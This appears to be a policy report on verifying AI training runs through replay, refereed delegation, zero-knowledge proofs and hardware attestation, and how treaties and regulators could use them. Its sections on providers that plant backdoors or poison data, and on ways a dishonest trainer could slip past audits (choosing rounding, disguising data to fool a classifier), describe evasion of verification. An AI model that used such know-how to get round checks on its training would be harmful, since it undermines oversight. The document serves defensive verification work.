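Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal of access as a violation, and presuming that a Prover who refuses has something to hide, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Agreeing on access in advance also helps. Teague and colleagues argue that a state that rejected a treaty clause on underwater sensors or surveys would attract suspicion before inspectors had searched anywhere. But governments have other reasons to keep foreigners out of military sites, so a refusal may make the Verifier suspicious but provides no evidence of what happened inside.

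Delay is harder to punish because each postponement may sound reasonable. In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the Verifier demand that the suspected clusters stay switched off during the investigation, so the state would gain no computing time there by stalling. A shutdown is expensive for an honest Prover, and it does nothing about clusters the Verifier hasn't found.

### When the risk of detection deters a state

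Shavit's checks are meant to deter a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to get away with it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* expresses the choice as an inequality. A rational state evades the rules only if

p × L < (1 − p) × G

where p is the chance of getting caught, L is the penalty and G is the gain from escaping detection. If the gain and the penalty are equal, any chance of detection above 50% deters the state. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance has to be above 90%.

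This formula assumes that a state gains nothing if it gets caught. That makes sense if inspectors stop the run early, but if they discover it afterwards, the state may already have copies of the model. It then keeps the gain either way, and the Verifier can deter it only if p × L > G. The difference is large:

| Chance of detection | Largest gain deterred if the state loses the model | Largest gain deterred if the state keeps the model |
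|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × the penalty | 0.5 × the penalty |
| 79% | 3.8 × the penalty | 0.79 × the penalty |
| 90% | 9 × the penalty | 0.9 × the penalty |
| 99% | 99 × the penalty | 0.99 × the penalty |

(The 79% is the chance of success in the earlier example that combined chip inspections with twenty replays.)

Even certain detection won't deter a state that would keep the model and values it more than it fears the penalty. A government might, for example, expect the model to give it a lasting military advantage. That advantage could also make other countries less able to punish the state, so the penalty would shrink as the advantage grew. Sanctions, export controls and military attacks also harm the countries that use them, so a state might doubt that others would follow through. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse the response to a violation, although deterrence depends on it as much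 as on detection.

The covert-adversary assumption makes the Verifier's job easier while it holds. MIRI argues that a defender can keep adding ways to detect an adversary that must stay hidden, and needn't block every leak. A leak of 5 kilobits per second, for example, would take over three years to smuggle out a model with 70 billion weights. The risk of exposure also accumulates over time. If each month of a secret project carried an independent 20% risk, the risk over a year would be 93%. But the risks aren't independent if the Verifier has the same blind spot every month. And a state that has stayed hidden until its model is nearly ready may decide it no longer needs to look compliant.

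### Mismatches that could be accidents

Deterrence also weakens if a state can blame a failed replay on a hardware fault. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to about thirty memory errors per billion device-hours. A month on 100,000 chips is 72 million chip-hours. If each chip counts as one device and nothing corrects the errors, an honest run of that size might contain about two errors at that rate. If the run were divided into 1,000 segments, about two of them would then fail an exact replay.

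In the earlier example of false alarms, a Verifier replays 20 segments from each of 1,000 runs. Suppose ten of those runs have false transcripts, each with a tenth of the record invented. The Verifier should catch about nine of the ten, but about 39 honest runs will also fail, so most of the accused could truthfully blame a fault.

A second mismatch in the same run is much stronger evidence of a false transcript. It would occur in about six of the ten false transcripts, but in fewer than one of the 990 honest ones. The Verifier should therefore respond to a first mismatch by replaying more segments. An honest mistake that affects the whole run, such as an unrecorded software setting, could make every segment fail, but all the segments should match once the Prover supplies the right setting. The hardest case is a run with only one false segment, because further replays will find nothing else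 wrong, just as they would after a memory error.

Baker and colleagues propose increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown, and finally a partial penalty. The partial penalty is meant to deter a state from committing a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. To apply it fairly, the Verifier could keep a tally of each state's mismatches. If faults affect one in 500 segments, an honest state should have about two mismatches in 1,000 replays, and would have eight or more only about 0.1% of the time.

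## What do commercial and decentralised networks show about replay?

A company that pays an unfamiliar provider to train a model faces a small version of the problem of verifying a treaty. It hands over data and instructions, gets back a file of weights, and can't easily tell whether the provider skipped some of the work or planted a backdoor. This is harder in decentralised networks, where the chips belong to many unrelated owners and nobody vouches for them. Here the provider is the Prover, and the customer, or whoever checks on the customer's behalf, is the Verifier.

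*Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi et al., 2025) distinguishes lazy providers, who skip work to save money, from adversarial ones, who manipulate the result and may spend more than honest work would cost. To catch lazy providers, the customer demands a compact record of intermediate results and recomputes a random few. An adversarial provider could pass this check by doing all the work, recording it truthfully and then reporting a different final result. The customer therefore has to recompute some jobs in full, and 50% confidence requires about half the original computing, averaged over many jobs. A state hiding a forbidden run is adversarial, so a protocol that stops only lazy providers would be of little use in a treaty.

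### Two providers and a referee

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapt a method called refereed delegation to AI training. Several of them work at Gensyn, a company building a blockchain-based network for machine learning. The customer gives the same job to two providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they don't, a referee, who may be the customer with a modest computer, finds out who is wrong:

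1. Both providers start from the same checkpoint, data and settings. Each saves checkpoints at, say, 20 points in the run and sends the referee their hashes.
2. The referee finds the first segment where the hashes diverge. The providers re-run only that segment, this time hashing 20 points within it. They repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step. For a run as long as Open-1B's, four rounds would be enough.
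3. Each provider lists the operations in that step in an agreed order, with hashes of what went into and came out of each one. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
4. If the providers list different operations, the referee consults the customer's specification. If the inputs differ, the referee traces them back to a checkpoint or an earlier operation that both providers accept. The referee has to recompute the operation only if the same inputs gave different outputs.

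A provider can't invent a new list of operations in step 3, because each checkpoint hash is the root of a Merkle tree built from that list.

Each provider re-runs less than 6% of the job with 20 checkpoints per round, and about 1% with 100. For a model with 8 billion weights, though, using 100 checkpoints increases the storage needed from hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes. Recomputing a single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

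The customer gets the right result if at least one provider is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their results agree and the referee never gets involved. If they cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's false result.

The customer also pays for the whole job twice. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* proposes reducing this cost by having the second provider replay only one randomly chosen interval between checkpoints. If one interval in a run of 100 were false, the replay would have a 1% chance of catching it, so Gensyn relies on a penalty much larger than the payment for the job.

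### Getting the same numbers from different chips

A referee can settle disputes this way only if honest providers get identical results. Providers often own different chips, which add numbers in different orders and so round differently. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes different chips add numbers in the same order.

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, where each number in the result is a sum of many products. A chip can calculate these sums in parallel without changing any of them, so RepOps lets it do so. Within each sum, the chip has to add the terms one at a time in a fixed order. It therefore does less work in parallel, and the cost depends heavily on the model and the chip:

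| Model | Task | Nvidia chip | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Training | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | Training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Fine-tuning with LoRA | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

On the 40 GB A100, two providers training the 1-billion-weight model would together use about 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary run. These tests used 32-bit numbers and one chip at a time. Large training runs use many chips, which also have to combine their results in a fixed order. Arun and colleagues left that problem for later.

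Srivastava and colleagues let each chip add in its own order and remove the differences afterwards. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which usually removes any disagreement between chips. Chips can still disagree when a value is close to a rounding boundary. When rounding to two decimals, for example, one chip might get 1.23499 and round it to 1.23, while another gets 1.23501 and rounds it to 1.24. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and an auditor with a different chip rounds them the same way. For values safely away from a boundary, the trainer logs an instruction to round normally.

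This gave identical weights on every pairing of three Nvidia chips, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2–1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3–1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed logs took up 96 megabytes per step for the classifier and 20 for the language model.

Those logs would be enormous for a large training run. The language model processed 512 tokens per step and produced about 39 kilobytes of log per token. At that rate, Open-1B's 400 billion tokens would produce about 16 petabytes, and a model of its size would need more per token. Nearly all of this data would be unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones.

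The logs also let a dishonest trainer choose some of the rounding. If it knows which chip the auditor will use, it can find the values where the auditor will copy its rounding and round them whichever way suits it. Srivastava and colleagues think this freedom is too small to plant a particular backdoor, because the trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings. Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees differences between chips will stay within the extra bits.

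Two of the same researchers have since helped develop a method that needs neither logs nor changes to the trainer's software. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly how the matrix units in Nvidia chips add and round. They inferred the order of addition by giving the chips small matrices containing huge numbers that cancel out and tiny numbers that are lost if the chip adds them to a huge one first. Using these rules, they reproduced multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices bit for bit on an ordinary processor, for three chip generations and three number formats. The auditor must know which chip the trainer used, and the software's own order of operations must still be fixed separately. An ordinary processor would be far too slow to repeat a whole run, but it could do the one operation that a referee needs.

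### Measuring the honest differences first

*OVIG* sets limits that allow for differences between chips. Before the job starts, someone trains honestly on several kinds of chip and measures how far the gradients differ. They sort these differences by size, take the values at 23 points from the smallest to the largest, and multiply each by a safety factor of three to get the limits. A committee later replays randomly chosen intervals and computes the gradients at its own endpoint and at the provider's. The provider fails if the differences between them exceed the limit at any of the 23 points. Cheating would be easier if the test used a single overall distance, which can hide a large change to a few weights.

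In tests on language and image models, this check caught every shortcut in the intervals it examined, including skipping part of a batch and reusing old gradients. The researchers also tried to steer three of the models towards chosen wrong answers, as strongly as the limits allowed. Such an attack passes the check by design, but it was too weak to change any of the 100 answers chosen for each model. A check that compared distances between weights, as in proof-of-learning, allowed larger deviations. With intervals of 2,000 steps, the attack changed all 100 answers for two of the models and 11 for the third. With fixed settings, the original check wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps, even without the safety factor. When limits measured on one dataset were reused for another, it wrongly rejected up to 1.1%, even with the safety factor.

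With a committee of five that audits 5% of the intervals, verification adds 14.3% to the computation. The provider stores about 50 gigabytes. Rounding logs would take about a thousand times as much, and keeping every step would take roughly 100 terabytes. But the test trained only 25 million of a model's 4 billion weights, and keeping the same checkpoints for all 4 billion would take about 8 terabytes. The design also does not cover attacks on the optimiser's state, and the measured limits may not hold for a substantially different model or type of chip.

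### Checking a model that the customer can't see

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who fine-tune a company's secret model without ever seeing its weights. AFTUNE divides a run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few training steps. The provider saves and hashes the boundary states, which are the values and gradients that pass between blocks and the weights and optimiser state at the start and end of each block. A checker can use these to recompute a single block without loading the rest of the model.

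After training, the customer chooses which blocks to check. A trusted execution environment in the provider's data centre recomputes them, and the customer learns only whether they match. For a model with 14 billion weights, the record-keeping added 11–28% to the training time, and checking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. Training on 2,048 examples, which normally takes under two minutes, required 179–304 gigabytes of storage.

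The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. Jin and colleagues calculated it for a model with 8 billion weights:

| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87% |
| Poisons a tenth of the data | 20%, at random | 36% |
| Poisons a tenth of the data | 10%, all where data enter the model | 98% |
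| Alters a fifth of the weights in one step | 30%, at random | 51% |

Focusing checks on the blocks where training data enter works well because only the first layers receive the data directly. If a model's 32 layers are split into groups of four, checking a tenth of all blocks can cover about four fifths of those where data enter. The provider must not learn of this preference before it has committed to the record, so Jin and colleagues recommend waiting until training is over to reveal it.

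AFTUNE also needs a tolerance for rounding. The researchers found that the manipulations they tried during training changed the weights by far more than rounding does. But for checking a model's answers, the tolerance needed with 16-bit numbers was large enough to hide an attack, so they recommend at least 32 bits.

### Deposits that cheats forfeit

Auditing 5% of a run will often miss a cheat, so commercial protocols add a financial penalty. In *OVIG*, the provider puts down a deposit and loses it, along with the payment, if any audited interval fails. Honest work pays better than cheating if

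deposit > [cost saved + (1 − p) × V] / (p − f) − R

where p is the chance of detection, f the chance that an honest provider fails, V the extra gain from an undetected cheat, and R the payment for the job. For the test job, with intervals of 2,000 steps, the amounts are small:

| Intervals audited | Cost of the committee | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.24 | $2,436 |
| 5% | $6.20 | $493 |
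| 10% | $12.40 | $256 |

The formula gives very different results when the gain from cheating is large. If a Prover saves no money by cheating but gains V, with p at 5% and f at 0.5%, the deposit would have to be about 21 times V, ignoring the payment. Raising p to 90% brings it down to 11% of V, but only because the formula assumes that a cheat who gets caught gains nothing. That assumption is reasonable when a customer can refuse the model, but not when a state can keep it. Someone outside the state's control would also have to hold the money, and it's hard to put a price on a military advantage.

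### What a treaty could borrow

Narrowing a dispute looks like the most useful idea. Suppose a replay on a trusted cluster doesn't match the Prover's record, and each side blames the other's machines. They could re-run the segment with a hash at every step, find the first operation where their results differ, and have a third party recompute it. Both sides are much more likely to trust a computer that only has to do one multiplication than racks of AI chips. But an honest Prover whose chip made a one-off memory error would lose such a dispute. A company can accept losing an occasional deposit, but a state would be accused of breaking a treaty.

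Reproducible arithmetic would also help, since the Verifier could check the work on chips from a different manufacturer. Commitments are also useful for verifying agreements and regulation. They add little work when checkpoints are occasional, since hashing the weights and optimiser state of a model with 8 billion weights takes about 15 seconds on an ordinary computer. They add more when the provider has to hash the values passing between layers, which accounts for most of AFTUNE's slowdown.

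The second provider is harder to replace, because nobody will repeat an entire frontier run for a treaty, and a company under the same government could collude with the developer. *OVIG* uses a committee instead, but a majority of its members must be honest, and the audits don't keep the data private.

A commercial customer decides in advance what the provider should do, and in AFTUNE it also supplies the data, so any departure from the instructions is cheating. Under a treaty, the Prover writes the declaration, so the Verifier must also work out whether the declared run was allowed.

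### What is in use

Gensyn has deployed Verde and RepOps in Judge, which its *Introducing Judge* describes as a system for verifiable evaluation of AI models. Judge checks how models were graded, not how they were trained. In late 2025 Gensyn listed it among the applications on its public test network. Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* credits that network with over 230,000 model trainings, but this is not a count of runs verified by replay. Penalties on the test network did not yet have real value. Gensyn's December 2025 press release, published by AAP as *Gensyn Launches $AI Token Sale on Sonar*, describes "real value and game theoretic security" as the next phase. The main network opened in April 2026 with a prediction market, and "auditable training" was planned for the third quarter.

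As of November 2026, Gensyn's developer documentation described a tool for reproducible inference but none for verifying training, and the company no longer maintained its test network's distributed training software. The inference tool supports models of up to 72 billion weights, which can be split across several chips. Each run produces a receipt that another person can check by repeating the run on different hardware. Part of the software is proprietary, which rival states would probably not accept.

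The other systems are research software, although Liu and Sharma have opened a public leaderboard where developers can submit certified training runs. Their largest tests used two chips.

Gensyn's receipts also show that software updates can interfere with replay, which would be a problem under a treaty too. An update changed the last bits of one operation's output, so some older receipts no longer match when checked with the current version. To replay a run years later, a Verifier would have to keep a working copy of the exact software that produced it.

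## Would zero-knowledge proofs or trusted execution do better?

Zero-knowledge proofs and attestation both aim to let a Verifier check training without re-running it, which would avoid the need for old software and secret weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover shows mathematically that the declared procedure produced the weights, without revealing them. With attestation, the chips that did the training sign a statement of what they ran. As of late 2026, neither can replace replay in an agreement between rivals, because nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a large language model's full training, and attestation convinces only those who trust the chip's manufacturer.

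### How a proof of training works

A proof is useful only if checking it takes much less work than repeating the computation. Matrix multiplication shows how this is possible. Suppose the Prover claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. If each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, repeating the calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications. The Verifier can instead pick a random list of 4,096 numbers, r, and test whether

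A(Br) = Cr

This takes about 50 million multiplications, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail.

Proof systems apply similar random tests to a whole computation, and the Verifier doesn't have to see the matrices:

1. The Prover commits to the data, the starting weights and the training procedure.
2. It runs a training step and commits to the intermediate values too.
3. It writes the step as a long list of equations that these values must satisfy. For functions that are awkward to write this way, such as exponentials, it uses a public table of answers.
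4. Random numbers that the Prover can't choose combine the equations into a few tests. These start from the step's output and work back, layer by layer, to the committed inputs. A false equation will almost certainly make a test fail.
5. The Prover masks its answers with random values, so that they reveal nothing except that the claim is true.
6. After doing this for every step, the Prover proves that all the proofs are valid and that each step starts from the weights the last one produced. The result is one short proof for the whole run.

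Rounding is a major reason why these proofs have taken so much computation. Proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic, but AI chips round their results. Rounding makes A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when C is right, so the quick test would reject honest work, as Peigné, Nguyen and Wang explain in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026). Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips did.

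The number of intermediate values is another problem. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion committed values for one 16,384-token text passing through a model with 32 billion weights. Training adds gradients and a weight update to each step, then repeats the step many thousands of times. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the run itself.

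### The largest proofs so far

Proofs of full training have covered only small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) reports that Kaizen (2024) needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving as many steps as Open-1B took would require more than two years. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports tens of seconds for zkDL on networks with 10 million weights. VeriLoRA proved one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds.

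*zkLLMPoT* also scales to 13 billion weights. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model of that size. This could help a Verifier test a secret model against a rule, but it is no substitute for replay because, despite its name, it doesn't prove how anyone trained the model.

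Inference is easier to prove than training because it involves no gradients, and researchers have made rapid progress. Solberg's system, Sable, took 92.5 seconds on one chip to prove a 4,096-token run of a model with 32 billion weights. Proving took 41–50 times as long as the computation, and a single processor core could check the proofs in under a minute. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge and would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses.

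FlashProve, which Anthropic describes in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), hides the weights. It works on a model with 401 billion weights, about 16 billion of which are active for any one token. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), its proofs take 71–93 times as long as the model normally takes to read the same text.

If training could be proved at Sable's ratio, proving Open-1B's 28-day run would take about three and a half years on the same 48 chips. Proving a random 2% of the run would take about 25 days, compared with 13 hours to replay it.

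Both systems also produce proofs about a whole-number version of the model. On one set of texts, Sable's version of its main test model gave the same most likely next token as the original only 86% of the time. A company could serve the whole-number version to its users, but for training, the developer would have to use whole numbers from the start, or the proof would not cover the real run.

Song's own system handles the real floating-point computation by checking random samples and allowing for rounding. But at its default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation for every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth takes about 6.6 times as many samples. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory that a proof system can tolerate rounding throughout, accepting results close to the exact answer and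 rejecting those far from it. The precision this method needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of successive operations, so it looks better suited to a single training step than to a whole run.

### Proving the arithmetic that chips really do

Peigné and colleagues argue that the huge cost comes from the way existing systems work, and that a different design could avoid it. Before training, the Prover publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training step. During training, its chips hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step, while network taps hash the traffic between machines. The Prover then supplies three types of proof:

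- A genesis proof, made at the start, covers one complete training step on examples that the auditor picks at random. It shows that the Prover's chips can carry out the committed procedure.
- Step proofs, made during or after the run, show that values chosen by the auditor follow from the committed ones and match the traffic that the taps recorded.
- "Ex-ante attestations" enforce promises that the Prover made before training, such as a limit on total FLOP. Each step proof includes a running total, and no valid proof exists once the total passes the limit.

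In a step proof, the Prover replays the chosen step on its own chips and feeds the intermediate values to a proof program, which checks a random sample of them. The program follows the chips' rules for floating-point numbers, including rounding, which takes an estimated 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

Sampling makes this feasible. At the proving speed Peigné and colleagues assume, checking every operation in one step of a model with 405 billion weights would take 1,024 chips about 170 years. Checking 4,605 random entries per product, for most of the matrix products, would take about seven hours. If 1% of a product's entries were false, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 10²⁰. But if only 0.01% were false, the check would find a false entry only 37% of the time.

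For a run of 100,000 steps, the paper suggests a mix of small and large proofs costing about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Only ten of these proofs would cover a full step, so a false claim about just a few steps could go undetected, as it could under replay.

Much of the design is still an estimate:

| Part | Measured | Estimated or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly reproducible training | 1.6–8.2% slower, for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s | Splitting layers across chips, as the largest runs do, might add 6–10% |
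| Hashing intermediate values | 1.6–3.3% slower with a simple program, not yet tested in realistic training | 0.5–1.5% with a better program |
| Proving a full training step in the chips' own arithmetic | Nothing for a language model | Seven hours on 1,024 chips, for 405 billion weights |
| Whole system | Nothing | 2–10% added to the cost of training, and a proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029 |

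Peigné and colleagues list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving a complete training step, including gradients, for a language model with at least a million weights. If they can't, they would have to redesign the protocol. Even a successful proof would leave a gap in scale, since the model in their cost estimates is about 400,000 times larger. Another open problem is that nobody has a standard way to match the traffic the taps record to the values inside the model.

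The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Faulty chips would also cause false alarms. According to the paper, 100 to 1,000 silent computing errors can be expected in a run of this size.

### Chips that sign for their own work

A trusted execution environment protects a program from the owner of the computer it runs on. The hardware encrypts the program's memory with keys that the owner never gets. It also hashes the software when it starts and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then check remotely which program is running, a process called attestation. Companies sell this combination of memory encryption and attestation as confidential computing.

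*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes trusted execution on a server with several recent AI chips. The main processor and the AI chips each supply a signed report, and the links between them are encrypted. The AI chips release the keys for a session only after the reports pass a check. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown below 7% when a model with 8 billion weights answers users, and near zero for one with 70 billion. Training may slow down more, because the chips exchange more data.

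The signature identifies the program but not the data it processed. To cover training, the program would have to hash its data and checkpoints and include the hashes in the signed statement. It would also have to link the statements from thousands of chips in many servers. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated attestation as still needing research before regulators could use it on AI chips.

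All this depends on the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's firmware, and the chip's ability to keep secrets from someone who can measure its power use or timing. An owner who extracts a chip's signing key can sign false statements about any work that chip did, and the Verifier can't tell them from true ones.

Rival states have a further reason to distrust chips' signatures. China can hardly rely on American chips to verify American training, since the US government could order the manufacturer to sign a false statement. The United States would doubt Chinese chips for the same reason. If China trained on American chips, the United States might accept the signatures, but China might worry that the chips were being used to spy on it.

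*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a design, FlexHEG, that tries to solve this with security hardware that both sides can examine. A second, simpler processor sits between each AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" can monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip, and it signs receipts for the work. Receipts from many chips can be combined into one claim, for example that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its signing key and can permanently disable the chip.

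The design would be public, and states could take sample devices apart to check that they match it. States could also give the processors rules to enforce, and changing those rules would require approval from several governments. The proposal estimated in 2025 that development would take several years. Peigné and colleagues estimate that developing any custom chip good enough for verification and installing it across data centres would take six to ten years. An early version could combine the security features of existing chips with a special network card for each server, though rivals would have less reason to trust it.

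### The three methods side by side

The best argument for zero-knowledge proofs is their secrecy, and for trusted execution it is low overhead. Replay's advantage is that researchers have already made it work on larger training jobs than either alternative.

| | Replay | Zero-knowledge proof | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the trainer | Storing checkpoints and, for exact replay, slower training, from a few per cent to several times | About 500,000 times the run for a full proof; an estimated 2–10% extra with sampling | Under 7% in tests of inference; perhaps new chips |
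| Cost to the Verifier | Proportional to the sample, such as 2% of the run | Under a minute on one processor core for Sable's proofs | Little to check signatures, more to inspect chips for tampering |
| Secrecy | Real weights go onto a trusted cluster | The Verifier learns little beyond the truth of the claim | Weights stay on the Prover's chips |
| Whom one must trust | Whoever builds and guards the cluster | The authors of the proof software and, in the sampled design, the makers of the taps | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
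| Largest training job shown | 2 billion weights in full; 14 billion with LoRA | Tens of millions in full; one LoRA step at 13 billion | None in these tests; 70 billion for inference |
| Readiness | Research software | Proof of concept by about mid-2029, if the open problems can be solved | On sale for users who trust the manufacturer; years away for rival states |

None of the three can show that the Prover ran nothing else. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that developers can get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors effectively. FlexHEG comes closest, because its processors could certify that nobody had used a particular set of chips to train a model above the limit, but someone would still have to find all the other chips.

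None of these methods can show that the declared procedure was safe, either. Zero-knowledge proofs may make safety harder to judge, because inspectors never see the data or the code and must rely on tests written as programs and built into the proof. Peigné and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on samples of the hidden data, but a Prover could study the classifier and disguise its data to pass. Similarly, a FlexHEG chip can confirm that a model searched for security flaws, but not whether its user meant to fix or exploit them.

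### Combining the methods

An agreement could start with replay and add proofs when they become practical. Both need reproducible training, early commitments and saved checkpoints, so the Prover could keep one set of records for both. But if Provers use only standard hash functions now, later proofs will require more computation. Peigné and colleagues estimate that proving a calculation with SHA-256, a standard hash function, takes about 100 times as many equations as with one designed for proofs.

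Proofs might be practical sooner for settling disputes. Once a referee like Verde's has narrowed a failed replay to a single disputed operation, the Prover could prove that operation without showing anyone its weights. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a proof of one operation would take about 20 seconds on 1,024 chips and cost $12.

Another combination uses a small trusted environment to check fast chips without security features. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a protected part of an ordinary processor holds the model and updates its weights, while untrusted AI chips calculate the gradients. The processor recomputes a random sample of the chips' work. This extends attestation to older AI chips, but the Verifier must still trust the processor's manufacturer.

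A Verifier could also use proofs for inference and replay for training. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help check compliance with rules that slow AI development. If an agreement banned all training, they could show that a company's declared answers came from a permitted model. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) cautions against concentrating on inference alone. Checking training is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

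## Could national regulators use replay?

A regulator that oversees companies in its own country has an easier job than a treaty's inspectors. Developers already have to declare details of their training that replay could test. But none of the main laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, appears to make developers keep a training run replayable or to let an authority re-run one.

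### What developers already have to declare

The European Union asks for the most detail. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep up to date "the technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing process". The provider must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and must publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must notify the European Commission.

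California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose much less about training. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a report on matters such as its intended uses. Developers with revenues above $500 million a year must also include summaries of their risk assessments. The reporting rules don't require developers to disclose how much computing the training took. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data they used to train it, according to CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*.

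New York and Illinois have also passed laws with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's threshold also includes a computing cost above $100 million.

The table sets out what replay could do for four kinds of claim, with the wording of the EU Act's annex on documentation:

| Claim | EU wording | What replay could test | What it would leave open |
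|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | "the computational resources used to train the model" | Operations per step, and whether the declared steps lead to the declared weights | Undeclared runs |
| Data used | "information on the data used for training, testing and validation" | Whether the declared batches produce those weights | Whether the public summary describes the data fairly |
| Filtering | "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)" | Whether the filtered data went into the model | Whether the filter removed what it should have |
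| Order of training stages | "training methodologies and techniques" | Whether each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced | Training after the last declared stage |

Filtering is a partial exception, because the regulator could also re-run the filter on a sample of the raw documents. This would take far less computing than re-running the training, but the developer would have to keep the documents it threw away.

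### No duty to keep a run replayable

The European Commission can itself evaluate a general-purpose model. Article 92 of the Act lets it request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is about access to the model but doesn't mention checkpoints or training data in their original order. The Commission might argue that its powers include replay. A developer that had already deleted its checkpoints could answer that nobody had told it to keep them.

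SB 53's retention rule covers only documents. A developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and that ban might cover a false account of training if the falsehood bears on that risk.

People disagree about how much checking the California law provides for, though its text better supports those who find it lacking. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an approach that trusts companies to disclose their practices and gives government bodies the power to verify those disclosures. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.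 Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise finds no mandatory audit and nothing on where training data came from.

SB 53 does leave one opening, because it requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". It could use this review to ask how an outsider would check a figure of 10²⁶ operations and which records they would need.

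*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also include civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

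The comparison mentions no duty to keep runs replayable or power to re-run them, though it is a summary and could easily have left out a record-keeping clause. The SAFE draft comes closest to needing replay. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". If CAISI limited training compute, someone would have to check how much each run had used. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

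### What a national regulator has, and what it lacks

A national regulator can go to court, whereas a treaty body needs the consent of the state it inspects. Depending on the law, the regulator can subpoena logs, invoices and emails, question engineers under oath, and fine a company that lies. A company that falsifies a transcript therefore needs its employees to stay silent when they could be prosecuted, and it can't protect them as a government could. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers.

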